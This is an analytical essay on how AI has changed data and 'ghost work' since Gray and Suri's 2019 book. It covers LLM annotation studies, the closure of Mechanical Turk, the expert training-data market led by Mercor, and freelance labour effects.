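Better AI has both created and replaced data work, meaning human work that produces, labels, rates or checks the material used to train and test AI. It has taken over many of the small tasks that Gray and Suri described, and it has created a market in which lawyers, doctors and screenwriters write and grade material for newer models. Companies spend far more on expert data work than they did in 2019, but there is little evidence that more people do data work overall.

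### What became of the book's examples

In the book, a stay-at-home father named Justin labels pictures of camelback couches. Gray and Suri explain that a search engine needed at least a few hundred labeled pictures to recognize one. A general-purpose model in 2026 has learned from vast numbers of images and captions, so a company can ask it to pick out the camelback couches. A company with 10 million pictures might still pay someone to check a sample, but it wouldn't need Justin to label them all. This weakens an important step in the paradox of automation's last mile. Companies can now often handle a new slang word or tax rule by adding a sentence to the model's instructions instead of paying people to label a new batch of examples.

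Captioners now also work on material for training video models. Katie Williams, a video editor, had been captioning and rating clips for the data company Mercor for six months when she spoke to the Wall Street Journal, as Futurism reported. Some of the remaining speech work is very detailed. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for a 2026 feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, which 凤凰网 published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). One of them, Ernest, lost his online tutoring job when his employer replaced him with a chatbot. He now plays one-minute conversations at a tenth of normal speed and marks to the millisecond when each speaker starts and stops.

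People who once rated search results now often rate AI-written answers. In September 2025, Wired reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, had laid off more than 200 people who did this work. According to Wired, internal documents suggested that the company was using their ratings to train a system that could rate answers automatically.

Content moderation has changed less completely. When TikTok put hundreds of British moderation jobs at risk in August 2025, it said automated systems already took down more than 85 percent of the content it removed. But it also planned to move some of the work to other offices and outside firms, so software would not replace all of those jobs. Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) describes Kenyans who still do underpaid moderation and AI training and have formed a Data Labelers Association to improve their conditions.

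Tax returns may keep people involved for a different reason. A model can read a new tax law as easily as an old one, but anyone paid to prepare a US federal return has to sign it. An accountant who checks and signs a return prepared by software is doing a last-mile task that exists because of the signature requirement, even if the software makes no mistakes. Her clients will probably want the same accountant next year, so the task is a poor fit for an anonymous crowd.

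### Models against crowd workers

Researchers began comparing chatbots with crowd workers soon after ChatGPT came out. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023), Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli gave ChatGPT and MTurk workers the same labeling jobs on 6,183 tweets and news articles, such as identifying a text's topic or the author's stance. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The model is now very old, so the gap would probably be larger today. But the study still relied on trained human annotators for the answers that counted as correct.

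*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a newer way to test whether a model can replace human labelers. At least three people label a modest set of examples. The test then leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the others at least as well as that person did. Across ten datasets, the best models passed on some and failed on others. If a model passes, a company can let it label everything else. Suppose three people each label the same 100 posts and the model labels the other 99,900. The job still needs people, as Gray and Suri would predict, but only for 300 judgments instead of 100,000.

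Crowd workers also began to use language models. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked a few dozen MTurk workers to summarize medical abstracts and estimated from their keystrokes and writing that 33 to 46 percent had used a language model. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* presents the top of that range as a finding about MTurk workers in general. This overgeneralizes, because the study was small and chatbots are unusually tempting for summarizing.

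Still, buyers who want human judgment have little use for a chatbot's answer submitted as a person's work. Partly for this reason, data companies now monitor their workers, and proof that a human did the work has become part of what they sell. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that contractors reviewing ChatGPT prompts lost their work after using AI tools, and that the agencies involved manage more than 10,000 people.

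### Freelance jobs after ChatGPT

Studies of freelance platforms also found replacement, though on a smaller scale. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) analyzed about 1.4 million job posts on a large platform from July 2021 to July 2023. They compared work ChatGPT could plausibly do, such as writing and coding, with work it couldn't easily do, such as video editing. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for the first group fell by 21 percent relative to the second. The remaining jobs were somewhat more complex and better paid.

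Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed freelancers on Upwork. Those in occupations more exposed to generative AI got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less than comparable freelancers in less exposed occupations. A strong record on the platform didn't protect them. The UN's development agency, UNDP (2025), likewise warns in its work on gig workers in India and Indonesia that even highly skilled freelancers may get fewer jobs and earn less.

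Both sets of results measure writing and coding relative to other freelance work, so the total number of freelance jobs could have grown. They also cover only the first months after ChatGPT's release, and the technology has improved greatly since. Still, the results count against Gray and Suri's expectation that professional work would keep moving onto platforms, because ChatGPT reduced demand for some of the projects they expected companies to split off from full-time jobs.

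AI has also created some freelance work. People without a programming background now build software by describing it to a chatbot, and some hire gig workers to repair the result, according to Jacobin's *AI Is Contributing to the Gigification of Work* (2026). This is a clear example of the paradox, but the work may not last, because software may take over the repairs too. The same article describes an advertisement for CodeRabbit, a program that finds and fixes bugs in AI-written code.

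### The end of Mechanical Turk

Amazon closed MTurk, the platform at the center of *Ghost Work*, on September 30, 2026, after 21 years. Krystal Kauffman had relied on it as a full-time job and later became an organizer with Turkopticon, a worker-run group. Kauffman (2026) writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that only a fraction of workers saw the banner announcing the closure. Most of the people she met heard about it from other workers, about a month before their income stopped.

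Amazon's notice that it was closing MTurk mentioned only an "assessment" and did not say that AI had replaced the crowd. On the same page, Amazon still advertised moderation and research as things people do much better than computers. Krista Pawloski, who started on MTurk in 2008 by tagging photos of clouds with words like "sky" and "daylight," blames neglect. In In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, she writes that Amazon had been quietly withdrawing for years and let competitors such as Appen, Prolific and Mercor take more of the market. She told CNBC that some insurance and travel companies were still using MTurk at the end and had 35 days to find a replacement.

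Amazon's other decisions are stronger evidence. On July 30 it also stopped accepting new customers for SageMaker Ground Truth, its service for labeling training data, and for Amazon Augmented AI, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. Augmented AI sends a model's uncertain results to a person for review, almost the same last-mile work that Ayesha does in the book. Amazon would probably not turn new customers away if it expected demand for such checks to keep growing, unless it thought its rivals had already won those customers.

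### A market for experts

Those rivals supply professionals, while MTurk offers tasks at a few cents each. Mercor began in 2023 as a recruiter that matched tech companies with engineers abroad, until AI developers started asking it for professionals who could produce training data. Similar firms include Scale AI, Surge AI and Turing. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) says they pitch themselves as a kind of Uber for AI-training talent. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) calls AI training the one clear example of new work AI has created.

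Dzieza says AI companies need professionals to judge work that a computer can't check. Models improved at programming by trial and error because a computer can test whether code runs, but there is no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI developers therefore pay professionals to write rubrics, which are detailed lists of what a good answer must contain, as well as ideal answers and questions that the current model gets wrong. In what Mercor calls "world-building," lawyers or consultants play the staff of an invented company and produce a hundred or more documents. A second team then uses the documents to write tasks that the model fails.

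This closely resembles the paradox, because better models created a need for harder tests that only people could write. It also supports Gray and Suri's point about open-ended work, since demand is strongest in fields where the right answer is hard to define.

The advertised pay is much higher than on MTurk. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering a civil rights attorney $400 an hour in October 2026. But the low-paid work hasn't disappeared. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report in Dawn, describes people who sort and annotate material so a model can learn to write autopsy reports.

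### More money, but for how many people?

Worker counts from these companies are hard to compare. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Amazon's documentation put MTurk's workforce at more than 500,000, but neither figure shows how many were active. Mercor gives a more useful figure, saying that about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week.

Mercor's finances allow a rough estimate of what those people earn. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarizes a report by The Information on a financial document. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and it pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Split evenly among 30,000 people, that is about $409 million over 26 weeks, or roughly $525 a week each. The headcount and the revenue don't cover exactly the same period, so the true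 average could be quite different. One advertisement that led to Mercor offered a starting rate of $45 an hour, at which $525 is the pay for less than 12 hours of work.

At the roughly $40 a day that Joan earned on MTurk, $409 million would pay about 79,000 people to work five days a week for six months. A company that replaced all its workers like Joan with Mercor's experts could therefore spend twice as much and still pay fewer people.

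Nobody has reliable counts of data workers for both 2019 and 2026, so the total might have risen. But changes at individual companies suggest a smaller and more specialized workforce. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had laid off about 500 people who annotated data for its chatbot, around a third of the team. xAI said it would expand its group of specialists tenfold, but didn't say how many of the laid-off workers could qualify for those jobs.

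### How long the new work lasts

Gray and Suri predicted that AI would create temporary labor markets, and work in the expert market has been temporary. Mercor hired a worker whom Dzieza calls Katya to write rubrics after she lost her content-marketing work to AI. She enjoyed the job and it paid well, but Mercor paused the project two days after she started and then canceled it. A later project was similar but harder, and paid $8 an hour less. The time a retail expert was allowed for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, and the expert turned to chatbots for help. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed about Mercor had seen demands rise while time limits and pay fell.

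New projects may replace canceled ones, so cancellations don't show that the market as a whole is temporary. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Brendan Foody (2026) argues that demand for specialized knowledge keeps growing as models improve, because every job will need its own AI agents. Foody runs Mercor and was announcing $750 million in new investment at a $20 billion valuation, so this is partly a sales pitch. He is also making Gray and Suri's argument that people keep finding new uses for AI, but with experts doing the work instead of the crowd.

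Mercor's projections are less encouraging for workers. About 91 percent of its revenue came from AI model developers in the first half of 2026, so a few companies could shrink the market by changing how they train models. Mercor expects less than a third of its revenue to come from AI model developers by 2030. It also expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, to rise from 33 percent to 56 percent. Contractors now get about 67 cents of each dollar of revenue, and under that plan they could get at most 44. Some researchers think simulated software environments, where a model practices a task and gets an automatic score, could replace some human feedback. Mercor bought a start-up that designs these environments in July 2026.

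### On demand or employed?

Gray and Suri were largely right about how companies would hire for this work. Mercor's experts are contractors. Managers may announce new tasks in a group chat half an hour ahead, and workers rush to claim them before they run out. Software tracks their computers, and they can lose pay for time it classes as unproductive. Many never learn which AI company they are working for, and confidentiality agreements bar those who do from telling anyone. An attorney earning $400 an hour can therefore be doing ghost work, as the book defines it. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the Communications Workers of America union, has sections on low wages, waiting for work and unpaid training.

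People who take these jobs often haven't chosen to leave steady ones. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and full-time employees looking for extra income. Katya's case fits Gray and Suri's picture of professionals ending up in gigs, except that her former clients had AI do her work instead of dividing it into tasks for a platform. She then found a gig in a separate industry that trains AI.

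Some last-mile work needs people on shift. Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time to advise its roughly 3,000 driverless cars in confusing situations, or about one agent for every 43 cars. These jobs exist because of automation, and passengers rarely see the workers, but a company that needs help within seconds at all hours has good reason to schedule trained staff. At that ratio, last-mile work can persist indefinitely and still employ far fewer people than the work that automation replaced.

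### How Gray's and Suri's views have developed

Gray's view changed little in the years after the book. In 2019 she told Hao that "we've completely built an economy around relying on contingent workers." In a 2021 discussion described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Robots are Coming, but We’ll Still Have a Global Digital Underclass*, she repeated that every technological development opens up a "field of needs that require human insights." She still used content moderation as an example of work that AI couldn't manage alone. In the same article, the host claimed that ghost work had grown during the pandemic but gave no figures.

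Gray put more weight on working conditions than on growth. She said the term refers to "not the work itself, but the work conditions," and that the problem was that society failed to value the people involved. That argument is valid whether the number of data workers rises or falls. It also applies to Mercor's contractors, whose high hourly rates haven't given them much control over their work.

Suri has moved to a different question. In *Working with AI* (2025), he and four Microsoft colleagues, Tomlinson, Jaffe, Wang and Counts, studied 200,000 anonymized conversations that people had with the company's Copilot chatbot in 2024. They classified each conversation by the work activity the user wanted help with and the one the AI performed, then scored occupations by how much of their work overlapped with activities that AI handled often and successfully.

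Interpreters and translators scored highest, with 98 percent of their work activities overlapping with common uses of Copilot, although *Ghost Work* had used live translation as an example of work from which it is difficult to eliminate people. Writers and sales representatives also scored high. But Suri and his colleagues warn that a high score doesn't mean an occupation will disappear. They note that cash machines automated a core task of bank tellers, yet banks opened more branches and the number of teller jobs grew. The study measures what people use AI for, not whether employers cut jobs or turn them into gigs, so it neither supports nor contradicts Suri and Gray's forecast.
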